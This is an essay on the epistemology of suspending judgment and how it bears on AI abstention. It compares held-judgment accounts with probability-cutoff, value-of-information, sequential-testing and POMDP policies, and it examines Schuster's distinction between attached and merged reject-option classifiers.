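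| Reason for waiting | A definitive test is on its way | She will judge better tomorrow |
| Review condition | A report arrives from the laboratory | Morning comes |
| Exit condition | The report gives a definitive result | She is alert and has compared the plans, or the deadline has come |

The division matters if, for example, the laboratory reports that it spoiled the sample. The patient then has reason to look at the question again but still can't answer it as she had planned. She might ask for another test, or decide that her history is good enough after all. McGrath's account doesn't settle which she should do. It also gives little guidance on when to drop a question or hand it to someone else, which are also exits on the held-judgment view.

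Some reviews can't be planned. In *Transitional Attitudes and the Unmooring View of Higher-Order Evidence*, Staffel discusses Sam, a detective who correctly concludes that Lucy stole some jewels. A colleague then points out that Sam is badly sleep-deprived, which has often led him to make mistakes. Sam has the same problem as the tired insurance chooser, but he notices it only after making up his mind. On Staffel's view, Sam's confidence in Lucy's guilt is no longer justified as a conclusion, but it may still be justified as a transitional attitude. He can go on thinking that Lucy is the likeliest suspect, but he shouldn't rely on that thought until he has taken a nap and checked his reasoning.

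Disagreement can reopen a question in the same way. In another of Staffel's examples, two friends split a restaurant bill, and one calculates that they owe $25 each while the other gets $27. *The Rational Inquirer* (2025) holds that someone who disagrees with an equally competent person has a duty to double-check, but may keep their original answer as a hypothesis in the meantime. A system would miss such reviews if it reconsidered open questions only on scheduled dates, or if it never returned to questions it had already answered.

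Postponement supports persistence most clearly of the three claims in the held-judgment view, because a postponement lasts until the awaited event. It supports the conditions claim nearly as well, since McGrath makes a time or condition part of what the person aims at. It supports independence less, because although the patient's response depends on more than how likely the spots are to be benign, the extra factor is the prospect of a better-informed answer, which a calculation of expected losses might also include.

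### Keeping a question open against the evidence

People can also abuse postponement. McGrath mentions a politician who suspends judgment on climate change, perhaps unconsciously, to avoid feeling pressure to act against his donors' wishes. He meets the definition of suspending judgment just as much as the patient does.

Simion (2024), in *Permissible Suspension and Evidence Resistance*, treats suspending judgment on well-supported claims as a typical way of resisting evidence. Some accounts of when suspension is permissible make this far too easy to excuse. If people may suspend judgment whenever they lack knowledge, a man who refuses to believe any expert on climate change may suspend judgment about it, because his refusal keeps him from knowing. If belief without knowledge is also forbidden, he must suspend judgment.

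In Simion's example, a sexist scientist named Gabriel suspends judgment on a hypothesis because one of his experiments strongly supports it and another strongly supports its negation. A colleague, Dana, then tells him about a serious flaw in the second experiment. He ignores her because she is a woman, and his suspension, reasonable at first, is no longer justified.

An exit condition doesn't automatically solve this problem. Suppose Gabriel planned to answer the question once his good evidence stopped conflicting. Dana's news meets that condition, but Gabriel doesn't believe it does, and McGrath's definition requires only that the person not yet believe that the conditions hold. So Gabriel is still suspending judgment, although he shouldn't be. To prevent this, exit conditions have to depend on the evidence available to the person, not on whether the person accepts it.

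Simion (2024), in *Inquiry and Permissible Suspension*, proposes that a person is justified in suspending belief in a claim only if she lacks enough evidence to justify believing it. The suspension must also come from a properly functioning capacity whose function is to produce knowledge, and such a capacity takes in easily available evidence. But a woman counting the windows of the Chrysler Building needn't form a belief about the man in a green hat leaving the station nearby, because she can't easily take in both.

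Gabriel fails this standard, but Schroeder's patient may fail it too. If her history justifies believing that the spots are benign, then under Simion's principle she isn't justified in suspending judgment, even with a definitive test days away. Simion could reply that the patient's history doesn't justify that belief. McCain denies that there is any duty to believe. He holds that a person needn't take any attitude to a claim, but that if she does, it should be the one that fits her evidence. This allows the patient to wait, but it also gives no grounds for objecting to a politician who never takes a view.

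McGrath tries to separate good waiting from bad by looking at the person's goals. One senator knows that the evidence for climate change is extremely good and wants to know the truth soon, but puts off judging to please his donors. He has most epistemic reason to judge now. Another senator conveniently cares far more about avoiding unfounded belief than about missing out on knowledge, so McGrath's rules seem to permit him to wait. McGrath answers that this senator morally ought to care more about missing out on knowledge, and that if he did, he would have most epistemic reason to judge now. That gives the right verdict, but it makes the original fault a moral one, whereas Simion complains that people who resist evidence are reasoning badly.

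The patient is waiting for a particular event on a roughly known date, and she will accept the result whichever way it goes. The subtler senator could review the question every year and find the evidence wanting each time. Neither account puts this difference at the centre. A review condition alone would not stop the senator. He would also need an exit condition, fixed beforehand, that evidence of attainable quality could meet.

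### Whether postponement is a judgment at all

Postponing a judgment may be a practical decision, like postponing a meeting. McGrath's own examples support this objection. A person offered $1,000 to wait three hours before forming a view on some question can coherently wait and collect the money, but she couldn't coherently become 50% confident of something for money. Jurors may also wait only because a judge told them to.

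Falbo similarly argues, in *Inquiry and Higher-Order Evidence*, that when people learn they may have reasoned badly, whether they should inquire further depends mainly on practical considerations. David Thorstad goes further, according to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a book of his, and concludes that epistemic norms don't apply to inquiry because no single aim, such as accuracy, structures it.

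McGrath replies that we can assess postponement as a means to an epistemic end. Waiting for the test is a good way for the patient to gain knowledge, whereas waiting for a cult leader's approval is not. He adds that the problem would remain even if we rejected his definition, because people put off judgments and we criticise them for doing it badly. He suggests that anyone who still finds the word "epistemic" out of place can keep his rules for forming beliefs and call them "practical-cum-epistemic".

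The objection seems right about what kind of thing postponement is, but it weakens the held-judgment view only slightly, because a standing decision can have reasons, last for days and include terms for review. The view's name is misleading, though, because between Monday and Thursday the patient has an open question and a plan for answering it, but has put off the judgment itself. The more serious consequence concerns independence, because if postponement is a decision about means and ends, we would naturally assess it by comparing the likely results of waiting with those of answering now. McGrath suggests comparing their expected epistemic value as one way to do this.

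## Whether a probability-based policy can do the same work

Defenders of the cutoff view can best reply by building on McGrath's suggestion that people compare the expected value of waiting with that of judging now. They can treat waiting, asking and answering as actions, assign a loss to each, and have the system choose the one with the lowest expected loss. The system would then follow a policy, a rule that specifies an action for every state it can be in. If the system waits, asks and answers at the right times under this policy, it is hard to see what a held judgment would add.

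### The value of information

The value of a piece of information is how much it lowers the expected loss of a decision. To calculate it, we update the probabilities for each possible result, find the best response, and average the expected losses of those responses, weighted by the probability of each result. We then subtract this average from the expected loss of the best response under the current probabilities. *Value of Information* (2026), a paper on when AI agents should question their users, credits the idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961).

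In the running example, answering "benign" at a probability of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.1, against 0.2 for a referral. Waiting for the definitive test prevents any error and has a loss of only 0.03, so the system should wait. If no test is coming, it should answer "benign" at the same probability. This also explains why Schroeder's patient does well to wait for her result.

Few tests are definitive. Suppose a test gives the right result for a certain share of both benign and malignant lesions. After a "benign" result, the clinic should always answer "benign", but its best response to a "malignant" result depends on the test's accuracy.

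| Accuracy of the test | Best response to a "malignant" result | Expected loss from waiting | Best choice now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | answer "malignant" | 0.030 | wait |
| 90% | refer | 0.076 | wait |
| 80% | refer | 0.102 | answer "benign" |
| 65% | answer "benign" | 0.130 | answer "benign" |

The 65% test would move the probability of "benign" to 0.94 or 0.83, but the clinic would give the same answer either way, so the test has no value to it. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) similarly states that a user's answer to an agent's question has positive value only if it changes the agent's beliefs, what the agent is authorised to do, or the value of its later actions. Asking for permission can therefore be worthwhile even when the agent has no doubt about the facts.

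Whether the system should abstain thus depends on what it can learn as well as on how probable its answer is, so any rule that considers only the present probability and fixed penalties for errors and referrals fails. With a definitive test on the way, the system should answer only when that probability is above 0.97, whereas Chow's rule put the cutoff at 0.8. But the example doesn't establish the independence claim, because the test also reduces the loss from not answering from 0.2 to 0.03. The clinic can state a test's accuracy and cost before it sees what the system does, so this explanation need not be invented afterwards to fit the system's behavior.

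### Wald's test

Sometimes one result isn't enough, and the system has to decide after each one whether to get another. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a rule for this in the 1940s, called the sequential probability ratio test. Suppose a clinic can order as many cheap tests on a lesion as it likes. After each test, it calculates the likelihood ratio by dividing the probability of all the results so far if the lesion is malignant by their probability if it is benign. According to TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)*, testing stops as soon as the likelihood ratio rises above an upper bound or falls below a lower one.

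The bounds come from the error rates that the clinic will accept. If it is willing to miss 5% of cancers and to flag 5% of benign lesions by mistake, they are approximately

0.95/0.05 = 19 and 0.05/0.95 = 1/19

Any series of results that reaches the upper bound is at least 19 times as probable for a malignant lesion as for a benign one. So if testing ends at that bound for 95% of malignant lesions, it can end there for at most 5% of benign ones.

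If each test is right two times in three, each result either doubles or halves the ratio, which starts at 1. A lead of four "malignant" results raises it to 16, which is below the bound, and a lead of five raises it to 32. The clinic therefore stops when either result leads by five. Because 32 exceeds the bound, the actual error rate is 1 in 33, or about 3%. The clinic needs about 14 tests on average, though five are enough if they all agree.

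Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that the sequential probability ratio test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with error rates at least as low, whichever hypothesis is true. In TU Berlin's demonstration, which uses normally distributed measurements, a test with a fixed number of observations needs roughly two to three times as many.

Wald's test is a cutoff rule. If the two diagnoses start out equally probable, stopping at a likelihood ratio of 19 or 1/19 means stopping at a probability of 0.95 or 0.05. Yet the question stays open from one test to the next, each new result is a review condition, and crossing a bound is an exit condition. So a system can satisfy the persistence and conditions claims while deciding by probability alone. It needs to store only the ratio, and therefore treats a lesion with twelve results favouring each diagnosis exactly like one that nobody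 has tested.

### Hidden states

Wald's test covers only two hypotheses and one kind of observation. The partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is more general. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought it from operations research into AI. In a POMDP, the world is in one of several states, which the agent can't see directly. Each action may change the state, brings a reward or penalty, and produces an observation that gives some evidence about the state. Asking a question can be modelled like any other action, because every action can both change the world and provide information.

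The best policy in a POMDP needs only the agent's current probabilities for the possible states, plus the time left if there is a deadline. The argument has four steps:

1. In the model, what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action.
2. An agent that knew the present state could therefore ignore its history.
3. An agent that doesn't know the state can update its probabilities after each action and observation. They then contain everything that its history reveals about the present state.
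4. Two histories that lead to the same probabilities therefore give the same prospects under any plan, so the same plan is best after both.

These probabilities can include more than confidence in the best answer. For the unfamiliar urn, they cover every possible proportion of blue marbles, which is enough to distinguish the urn from the fair coin.

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the result with an agent in front of two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the reward's door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's correct side 85% of the time. An agent that starts with no idea where the tiger is and hears it on the left becomes 85% sure it is there. A second sound from the left makes the agent 97% sure, while a sound from the right takes it back to 50%. If the game goes on indefinitely, with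 later rewards counting for less, the agent should listen until it has heard the tiger twice more on one side than on the other. If listening is correct only 65% of the time, the lead has to be five.

A deadline changes this. The game moves the tiger at random whenever the agent opens a door. An agent that is 95% sure of the tiger's side should open the other door if it has one action left, but should listen if it has two. If it opened a door first, it would have one action left and no idea where the tiger was, so it does better to listen first and make its one choice safer.

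The tiger problem also shows that simpler methods, which judge questions one at a time, can miss a series of questions worth asking. The rule in *Value of Information* asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the penalty for asking, and acts as soon as no question has a positive net value. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) likewise values a question on the assumption that the agent will act immediately after the reply. Suppose that the agent at the doors may also walk away with 0 points. After one sound it would be 85% sure, and opening a door would have an expected score of −6.5, so it would walk away whatever it had heard. An agent that looks only one question ahead would therefore leave without listening. But listening until it had heard the tiger on one side two more times than on the other would use about 2.7 points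 on average and raise the expected score from opening a door to about 6.7, a net gain of 4.

The general result has demanding assumptions. Kaelbling and colleagues assume a complete and correct model of how the world works, along with known rewards. The agent must update its probabilities correctly and have time to find the best policy. The state must include anything else that affects the outcome, such as the clinic's promise to phone a patient by Friday. As with thresholds, researchers must specify the states and rewards before they look at what the system did, or the theory would fit any behaviour.

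### When deliberation takes time

Even small problems allow a huge number of plans. A plan for the tiger problem specifies a first action and what to do after each of the two possible sounds. There are 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three and more than 14 million for four. Algorithms can discard most of them early, but Boutilier and Poole, in *Computing Optimal Policies for Partially Observable Decision Processes using Compact Representations*, still say that finding optimal policies this way takes a lot of computation.

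Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, argue that agents with limited time and knowledge need commitments, because the world may change in ways that undermine their reasoning while they weigh their options. Their proposal builds on Bratman's theory that an intention guides later reasoning as well as causing action. An agent that intends to attend a meeting at one o'clock starts to reason about how to get there, and stops considering options that would make it miss the meeting. In their proposed design, a filter discards options that conflict with existing plans. The agent weighs a conflicting option against its plan only if the option meets certain conditions, which trigger a separate override mechanism.

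Their example is a robot called Rosie that sets out to repair a computer display by replacing its picture tube. If Rosie finds that someone has turned the contrast off, it should reconsider, because turning the contrast up is much cheaper than replacing the tube. If it finds that the old tube is repairable, comparing repair with replacement may take so long that the small saving isn't worth the delay. If there is a slightly better spare tube in the room, Rosie may do best to ignore it and fit the one it brought. It would have chosen the spare on reflection, but the improvement would have been too small to justify the time spent reflecting.

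No override mechanism gets every case right. One that avoids more pointless reconsideration will also miss more good opportunities. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, explains that this is unavoidable because the check has to take less effort than full deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate every time. And if the check always predicted the outcome of deliberation, there would be no need to deliberate. Cariani proposes that an agent reopen a plan when a rival option is good enough in some respect the agent can assess with almost no effort. A clinic could similarly reopen a waiting case at once if the patient reports bleeding, but not whenever someone uploads another photograph.

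In *Bibliography*, a list of his work with abstracts, Holton extends this account of intention to belief. He regards beliefs as stable, all-or-nothing states that let creatures with limited minds plan and coordinate, and he doubts that people have credences as philosophers usually understand them. On his view, it should take more to reopen a settled question than it would have taken to influence the original decision. Someone who has chosen a restaurant after reading many reviews can ignore one more review, but not a fire in the kitchen. This may well be true of people, but it carries over only partly to classifiers, which can easily store and compare millions of probabilities but need a lot of computation to plan several steps ahead.

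Holton gives a different reason for commitment in his work on temptation. Temptation tends to change a person's beliefs about what is best, so someone who reconsiders a resolution at the wrong moment may sincerely conclude that she should break it. He argues that it can be rational for her not to reconsider. Similarly, a doctor who knows that she judges photographs carelessly on Friday evenings could decide on Monday to leave a case open until the test result arrives. Such resolutions are unnecessary in the theory of POMDPs, which assumes that the agent always updates its probabilities correctly. Its defenders can reply that the doctor should treat her Friday opinion as weak evidence about the lesion instead of as her real probability. That is right in principle, but she would have to know roughly how distorted the opinion will be and remember this on Friday.

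### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

Researchers tested the value of commitment in a simulation called the Tileworld. *Introducing the Tileworld* describes a simulated robot in a changing, unpredictable environment, and experimenters can vary the features of both. In the original version, the robot moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes, which appear and disappear as it works. The robot wastes time if it keeps stopping to choose the best hole, but it misses better holes if it never stops.

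Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared agents in a simplified Tileworld. According to Cariani, a cautious agent reconsidered its plan at every clock tick, a bold one only after finishing its current plan, and an intermediate one after a fixed number of ticks. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, since they wasted no time reconsidering, while cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

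In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the experiment in a more complex Tileworld, where the robot also had to refuel and build stockpiles of tiles. Her agents used the kind of filter that Bratman and colleagues had proposed, instead of reconsidering at fixed intervals. She tested 14 levels of commitment at each of 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination, or 7,854 in all. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, a tick being the time the robot takes to move one unit of distance.

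Agents with stronger commitments tended to score higher. The gap between the most and least committed agents was statistically significant at nine of the eleven rates of change, though not enormous. The exceptions were the slowest world, where scores varied too much from trial to trial for the gap to reach significance because the agent could sometimes complete every task, and the fastest, where both agents failed at almost everything.

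Pollack found that the benefit of commitment grew as the world sped up, reached a peak and then shrank. In a slow world, an agent has few new options and plenty of time to think about them, so ignoring them helps little. As the pace rises, stopping to think does more harm, but so does missing a good opportunity. Cautious agents never overtook committed ones in her experiment, but they did best in the fastest worlds in Kinny and Georgeff's. The difference may come from Pollack's filter, which lets a committed agent respond to an unusually good option, while a bold agent in Kinny and Georgeff's experiment had to finish its plan first.

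These experiments concern plans for action, so they support the held-judgment view only by analogy. They show that not reconsidering can help when thinking uses up time that an agent needs for something else. A classifier isn't short of time in this way while a photograph waits three days for a test result, since it could recalculate its probability every second with very little compute.

### The cost of changing course

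The argument from limited computation is much weaker if reconsidering takes little computation. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) derives this result for agents that can either repair a damaged plan or make a new one. If making a new plan takes no resources and replanning is otherwise the better choice, the best policy is to replan at every disturbance, unless there is a separate penalty for changing plans. According to the paper, this is likely to matter for agents based on language models, which make planning easier. But if the penalty is too high, an agent will keep repairing a plan that it should have replaced. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) likewise counts instability as a drawback of replanning, along with computation and delay.

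In the clinic, most of this loss would fall on other people. Suppose a lesion has a 0.7 probability of being benign, so answering has an expected loss of 0.3. A laboratory delay then raises the loss from waiting to 0.22. For a new patient, the clinic should choose referral, which has a loss of 0.2. But another patient has already arranged her week around the test, and rearranging it would add a loss of 0.05. Referral now has a loss of 0.25 for her, so the clinic should keep waiting. The best response depends on whether the clinic has already left the question open, even though the two lesions have the same probabilities. The persistence claim is about this kind of dependence on the past. A POMDP can represent it too, as long as the state records which arrangements the clinic has made.

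### Possibilities missing from the model

A policy can't account for a state that isn't in its model. Suppose an echo makes listening useless in the tiger problem. The agent may hear the tiger on the left, then on the right, and so on, so that its probability returns to 0.5 after every second sound. If listening were 85% reliable, the chance that the first ten pairs of sounds would all disagree would be about one in 860,000. A person would suspect that something was wrong, but the agent would go on listening and taking the penalty each time, because its probabilities are the same as when it started.

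Designers can fix this by adding to the agent's model the possibility that its hearing is useless. An agent that initially gave this a probability of 0.001 would raise it to about 0.46 after ten contradictory pairs of sounds. But designers have to anticipate the problem to include it. A simpler safeguard is to hand the question to someone else after twenty sounds without a decision. This works even if nobody anticipated the cause, whether it is an echo, a broken microphone or a second tiger.

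A cutoff policy can include a time limit. But the designer can't derive this particular limit from expected losses in the model, because such a long run of contradictions has almost no chance of happening under the model. The limit reflects doubt about the model itself. Bratman and colleagues have the same concern when they say that agents must sometimes reconsider plans because of unanticipated events.

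### Behaviour, computation or description

The held-judgment view calls for different behaviour from Chow's rule, because a system with a fixed confidence cutoff of 0.8 will answer at 0.9 even when an easy, definitive test will soon be available. It needn't call for different behaviour from a full policy. Kaelbling and colleagues show that an agent can follow the best policy for the tiger problem without storing any probabilities. They represent the policy as a graph in which each node specifies an action and each sound leads to another node, so the agent only has to remember its current node. After one sound from the left, for example, it is at a node where another sound from the left leads it to open the right-hand door, and a sound from the right sends it back to the start.

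Someone could describe that node as a probability of 0.85, or as an open question with a review condition and an exit condition. Both descriptions fit, and watching the agent wouldn't show which is better. So when the model is complete and the best policy is feasible to compute, the two views differ only in description. The cutoff view does explain more, because it lets us derive the exit condition from the reliability of listening and the penalties, while the held-judgment view would only let us record that the agent waits for a lead of two.

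When computation is limited, the systems work differently, and this can affect what they do. One test is to bring a system to the same probabilities by two routes, with the same time left and the same penalties for changing course. An ideal probability-based policy must respond the same way both times, unless two options are tied. A system with commitments may keep waiting after the first route and answer after the second, because only the second triggered a review. This difference isn't necessarily a defect. In a passage that Cariani quotes, Bratman holds that declining to reconsider is rational if it comes from habits that are reasonable to have, and that we can judge those habits broadly by their consequences.

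Judging commitments this way still bases the design on probabilities and losses, even when the system doesn't calculate with them at every step. Engineers can run simulations, as Pollack did, and compare average scores to choose how readily an agent should reconsider its commitments. The held-judgment view then describes a good way to build a limited system, but it doesn't provide a different standard for when the system should answer. The view has a stronger case where the model may be incomplete, because a simulation can't measure how well a review rule protects against failures that nobody thought to simulate.

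## Whether classifiers that abstain suspend judgment

A lesion classifier should give neither of its labels if someone uploads a coffee stain. In a 2025 paper in *AI & Society*, Schuster argues that whether such a response amounts to suspended judgment depends on how engineers build the option to abstain into the classifier.

### Ambiguous inputs and outliers

Schuster separates two reasons for a classifier to abstain. In *ambiguity abstention*, the input seems to fit more than one class, like a dog with the build of one breed and the coat of another. In *outlier abstention*, the input is unlike the training data. A dog-breed classifier should abstain on a cat, because none of its possible answers is right. It may also have reason to abstain on a husky in the snow if all its training photographs were taken in summer. In that case the right answer is among its options, but the classifier has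 little basis for choosing it.

She matches these to two kinds of justification that Zinke distinguishes. A person has a *privative* justification for suspending judgment when she lacks good enough reason to believe any of the answers. She has a *positive* one when something directly supports suspending, for example when a cup is on the border between blue and green. In Schuster's view, ambiguity gives a privative justification, because the evidence supports two classes and nothing supports abstention itself. Being an outlier gives a positive one, and a system can detect outliers before considering any of the answers.

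This match is loose. A colour classifier would treat the borderline cup as ambiguous, although the cup is a standard example of positive justification. A person with hardly any evidence either way has a privative justification, and a dog classifier faced with a cat seems to be in a similar position. The distinction between the two kinds of input is still useful, because a cutoff can handle one well and miss the other.

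### How a cutoff misses an outlier

Suppose a simple classifier judges lesions by their width *w* in millimetres, and gives "malignant" a probability of

1/(1 + *e*^(5 − *w*))

The classifier was trained on lesions 2 to 8 mm wide, and within that range its confidence in either label never exceeds about 0.95. If someone uploads a picture of a coffee stain 30 mm wide, the formula gives "malignant" a probability about one part in 70 billion short of 1. This is because the classifier's confidence depends only on distance from the boundary between the two labels, and the stain is far from that boundary as well as from every training example.

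Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that this problem has no simple fix. A classifier's uncertainty about which label to assign differs from uncertainty about whether any label applies. When they tested 14 image classifiers with cutoffs that let through 95% of ordinary images, more than 60% of the outliers also got through on average. The classifiers made the opposite mistake too, becoming unusually uncertain about photographs that could fairly carry several labels, even though these came from the same collection as the training images.

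A separate check for unfamiliar inputs doesn't reliably solve the problem, because it often uses features that the classifier learned for another purpose. When Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, such a check rated a dog as stranger than a familiar image only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) ran an easier test using images of random pixels. None of the 16 abstention methods rejected all of these images on every dataset, and the best still accepted about 22% of them on average.

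None of this refutes the cutoff view as an account of rational abstention. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the photograph shows no lesion, and a 95% chance that "benign" is correct if it does show one. The probability that "benign" is correct is then 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38, well below a cutoff of 0.8, so the system should abstain. The classifier fails to abstain on the outlier because it reports 0.95 instead of 0.38.

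The 60% is hard to calculate because an engineer must know how common outliers are and what they look like. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class for everything else. It put bottles and cans in the third class because they resemble cups, but it failed on hamsters and mice.

### Attached and merged systems

Schuster also distinguishes systems by how they come to abstain. In an *attached* system, a separate test can stop the classifier from giving a label. The test may run before the classifier, as when a program rejects a photograph that is too unlike the training images. It may also run afterwards, withholding the label the classifier picked if that label's probability is below a cutoff.

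In a *merged* system, abstaining is one of the outputs that the classifier learns to give. Engineers can label some training images "abstain", such as blurred photographs or pictures of cats, and the classifier then learns to abstain in the same way as it learns to identify a breed. But labelling takes time, and people are often bad at guessing which images will be hard for a machine. Engineers can instead keep the ordinary labels and change the loss that training minimises, so that the right label has a loss of 0, a wrong one has a loss of 1, and abstaining has a loss of *a*, somewhere in between.

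Training with this loss can teach a system to abstain without any examples of abstention. Suppose *a* is 0.2, and 70% of the lesions with a certain appearance are benign. On those lesions, always answering "benign" has an average loss of 0.3, while abstaining has a loss of 0.2, so training favours abstention. With two labels, abstaining never lowers the average loss if *a* is above 1/2, but with four labels, such as four breeds of dog, that limit rises to 3/4.

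### Schuster's argument

Schuster argues that only merged systems qualify as suspending judgment. Her reasoning has five steps:

1. Suspending judgment is a response to the same question that a belief would answer.
2. When an attached system abstains, it responds to a different question, which is whether an answer to the first would be certain enough.
3. So an attached system does not suspend judgment when it abstains.
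4. When a merged system abstains, it responds to the original question, because abstaining is one of its possible outputs alongside the labels.
5. So of the two designs, only the merged one can suspend judgment.

In the clinic, the original question is whether the lesion is benign or malignant. An attached system might answer "benign" with a probability of 0.75, and then answer "no" when asked whether 0.75 is high enough.

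Schuster also compares the two ways of training a merged system with two forms of suspension described by the philosophers Ferrari and Incurvati. A system that learned from images labelled "abstain" resembles someone who thinks a question has no determinate answer. One that learned from the modified loss resembles someone who thinks there is an answer but their present evidence doesn't reveal it. As Schuster acknowledges, the first comparison fits badly with her definition of abstention as giving none of the available answers, because labelling images "abstain" adds an answer to the list. Her best case is therefore the system that learned from the modified loss.

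### The same rule in both designs

In *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (2015), Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal show that the ideal classifier for the modified loss follows Chow's rule. Schuster acknowledges this in a footnote. An attached system with accurate probabilities and a cutoff of 1 − *a* follows the same rule, so the two designs can respond identically to every photograph.

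Engineers can set a penalty for abstaining, limit the error rate and answer as many cases as possible, or fix the share of cases answered and make as few errors as possible. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc and Prusa, 2021) proves that all three goals lead to the same strategy, an ideal classifier combined with a selection function that decides when to use its answer. So a system that attaches a selection function to a classifier can always achieve the best possible behaviour.

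Identical behaviour doesn't refute Schuster, because her claim is about what produces the behaviour. Two people may both decline to answer, one because she is undecided and the other because she is keeping a secret. But the difference between the designs is also hard to find in their internal workings. With a cutoff of 0.8, at most one label can pass. As Ramaswamy and colleagues point out, a program can therefore check whether any label passes without first finding the most probable one. It outputs the passing label if there is one and otherwise abstains. Such a program makes the same decisions as an attached system with the same probabilities, but it doesn't answer the original question before abstaining. If Schuster's distinction depends on the order of these steps, a programmer could change whether the system suspends judgment by reordering a few lines of code, without changing any of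 its decisions.

Real systems make the distinction less clear. Schuster lists SelectiveNet (2019) among the merged systems, but according to *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026), one part of it produces the label and another produces a score that determines whether to use that label. By Schuster's second premise, SelectiveNet's abstentions therefore answer a different question from its labels. Deep Gamblers, also from 2019, is a clearer example of a merged system because it has an extra output for abstention. Even so, Pugnana and colleagues treat that output as a score and set a threshold on it to reach the coverage they want.

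*Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) attributes the success of such designs to better training of the classifier, not to their special mechanisms for abstaining. It recommends training the system in the merged way, then ignoring the abstention output and applying a cutoff to the top label's probability, as an attached system does.

The two designs can behave differently when the classifier is imperfect, as all real classifiers are. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) reports an argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that training a classifier first and adding a cutoff later is generally not the best available approach unless the classifier is ideal. For example, a classifier that can draw only a straight boundary between the labels may do better if it can abstain on a confusing group of lesions and fit the boundary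 to the rest.

Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 44 datasets and found no general advantage for merged systems. Most methods did not differ significantly in error rate. On two-label tasks, when methods answered about 70% of cases, a simple cutoff on the top probability made 36% as many errors as always guessing the most common label. Deep Gamblers, a merged method, made 56% as many. Self-Adaptive Training, another merged method, was never significantly worse than the best method.

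### The second question

Schuster also assumes that checking whether an answer is certain enough makes a system less like one that suspends judgment. On Raleigh's account, it should make the system more like one, because suspending judgment involves believing that one can't yet tell. The veto in an attached system is the closest thing in either design to an opinion about one's own evidence.

Schuster gives two replies to this objection. The first is that the attached system was never undecided, since it had already chosen a label. But a doctor can think a lesion is more likely benign than malignant and still suspend judgment, so choosing the likelier label isn't the same as settling the question. The second is that the classifier and the test are arguably two systems, in which case neither assesses its own evidence. This reply works only if there is some independent way of counting systems.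 Otherwise it just restates the difference between attached and merged designs.

She sees a better parallel in a merged system trained on the modified loss, because it learns to treat abstaining as a smaller loss than answering. But that comparison is part of the training procedure. Once trained, the classifier maps a photograph to one of three outputs, and it need not represent how good its evidence is.

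### Autonomy and the smudged images

Schuster gives two further reasons to prefer merged systems. The first is that they abstain more autonomously. By autonomy she means only that the system learned some of the route from input to output, rather than the programmer fixing all of it. In a typical attached system, the veto is a cutoff that a programmer wrote, whereas a merged system learns which features of an input go with abstention.

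This is a fair description of simple attached systems, but some attached tests also learn. Pugnana and colleagues describe ConfidNet, which adds a second network to a finished classifier. The second network learns to estimate how much probability the classifier gives to the true label, so it learns which images tend to get unreliable answers. In merged systems, people still choose *a*, which strongly affects how often the system abstains.

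The second reason is that merged systems can explain their abstentions better. Schuster's main evidence is a 2019 experiment by Thulasidasan and colleagues. They took 10% of a classifier's training images, added a smudge to each one and replaced its label with a random one. No image had the label "abstain". Since nothing in a smudged image predicted its label, any answer was likely to be wrong. Abstaining had a lower loss, so the classifier learned to abstain on smudged images. A heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the output highlighted the smudge.

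A second experiment used randomised labels for all the monkey images and no smudges. This time the heat maps highlighted typical features of monkeys, so the classifier had found the unreliable group without any artificial mark.

Schuster concludes that a merged system can point to the features that made it abstain, while an attached one can directly report only that its confidence was too low. The experiments show that a merged system can learn to link features to abstaining, but those features may not be good reasons for doubt. Suppose one hospital mislabelled its lesions and put a ruler in every photograph. A merged classifier might learn to abstain whenever a ruler appears. A heat map highlighting the ruler would help engineers find the fault, but the ruler is no reason to doubt that a new patient's lesion is benign.

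Attached systems can also provide more explanation than Schuster's contrast suggests. Their confidence depends on the image, so engineers can investigate which parts of the image lowered it. Schuster accepts that people could use an explainable classifier to work out that a dog's head looks like one breed and its tail like another. That explanation is more useful for an ambiguous photograph than a highlighted region.

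### Which theories either design could satisfy

Some theories of suspended judgment set conditions so weak that both designs nearly meet them. Guilielmo's account requires that someone finish examining a question and form no belief because any verdict would be arbitrary. If running the classifier counts as examining the photograph, an abstention after an ambiguous result looks much like this. Guilielmo also thinks that suspension is usually brief, so on this account it doesn't matter that the classifier retains nothing about the case.

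Two other theories suit attached systems better than merged ones. Flamini's detective believes that Tex is guilty but doesn't use this belief in her investigation. Similarly, an attached system has a label that plays no part in the clinic's decision, so on this account it can suspend judgment even though it has already chosen a label. The likeness is limited, because the detective sets her belief aside deliberately. Brössel and Eder's weak suspension, in which a person's reasoning strategies conflict, has a closer counterpart in ensembles. Engineers train several networks separately and have the system abstain when their outputs conflict. This method did best on the random pixels.

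The remaining theories require an attitude that neither design has. Friedman requires some interest in the answer, Masny requires an intention to judge, and McGrath requires an aim of judging later or when certain conditions hold. Wagner requires a commitment to indecision. Raleigh requires no such aim but does require a belief about one's evidence, and comparing 0.75 with 0.8 is at most a crude substitute for that belief.

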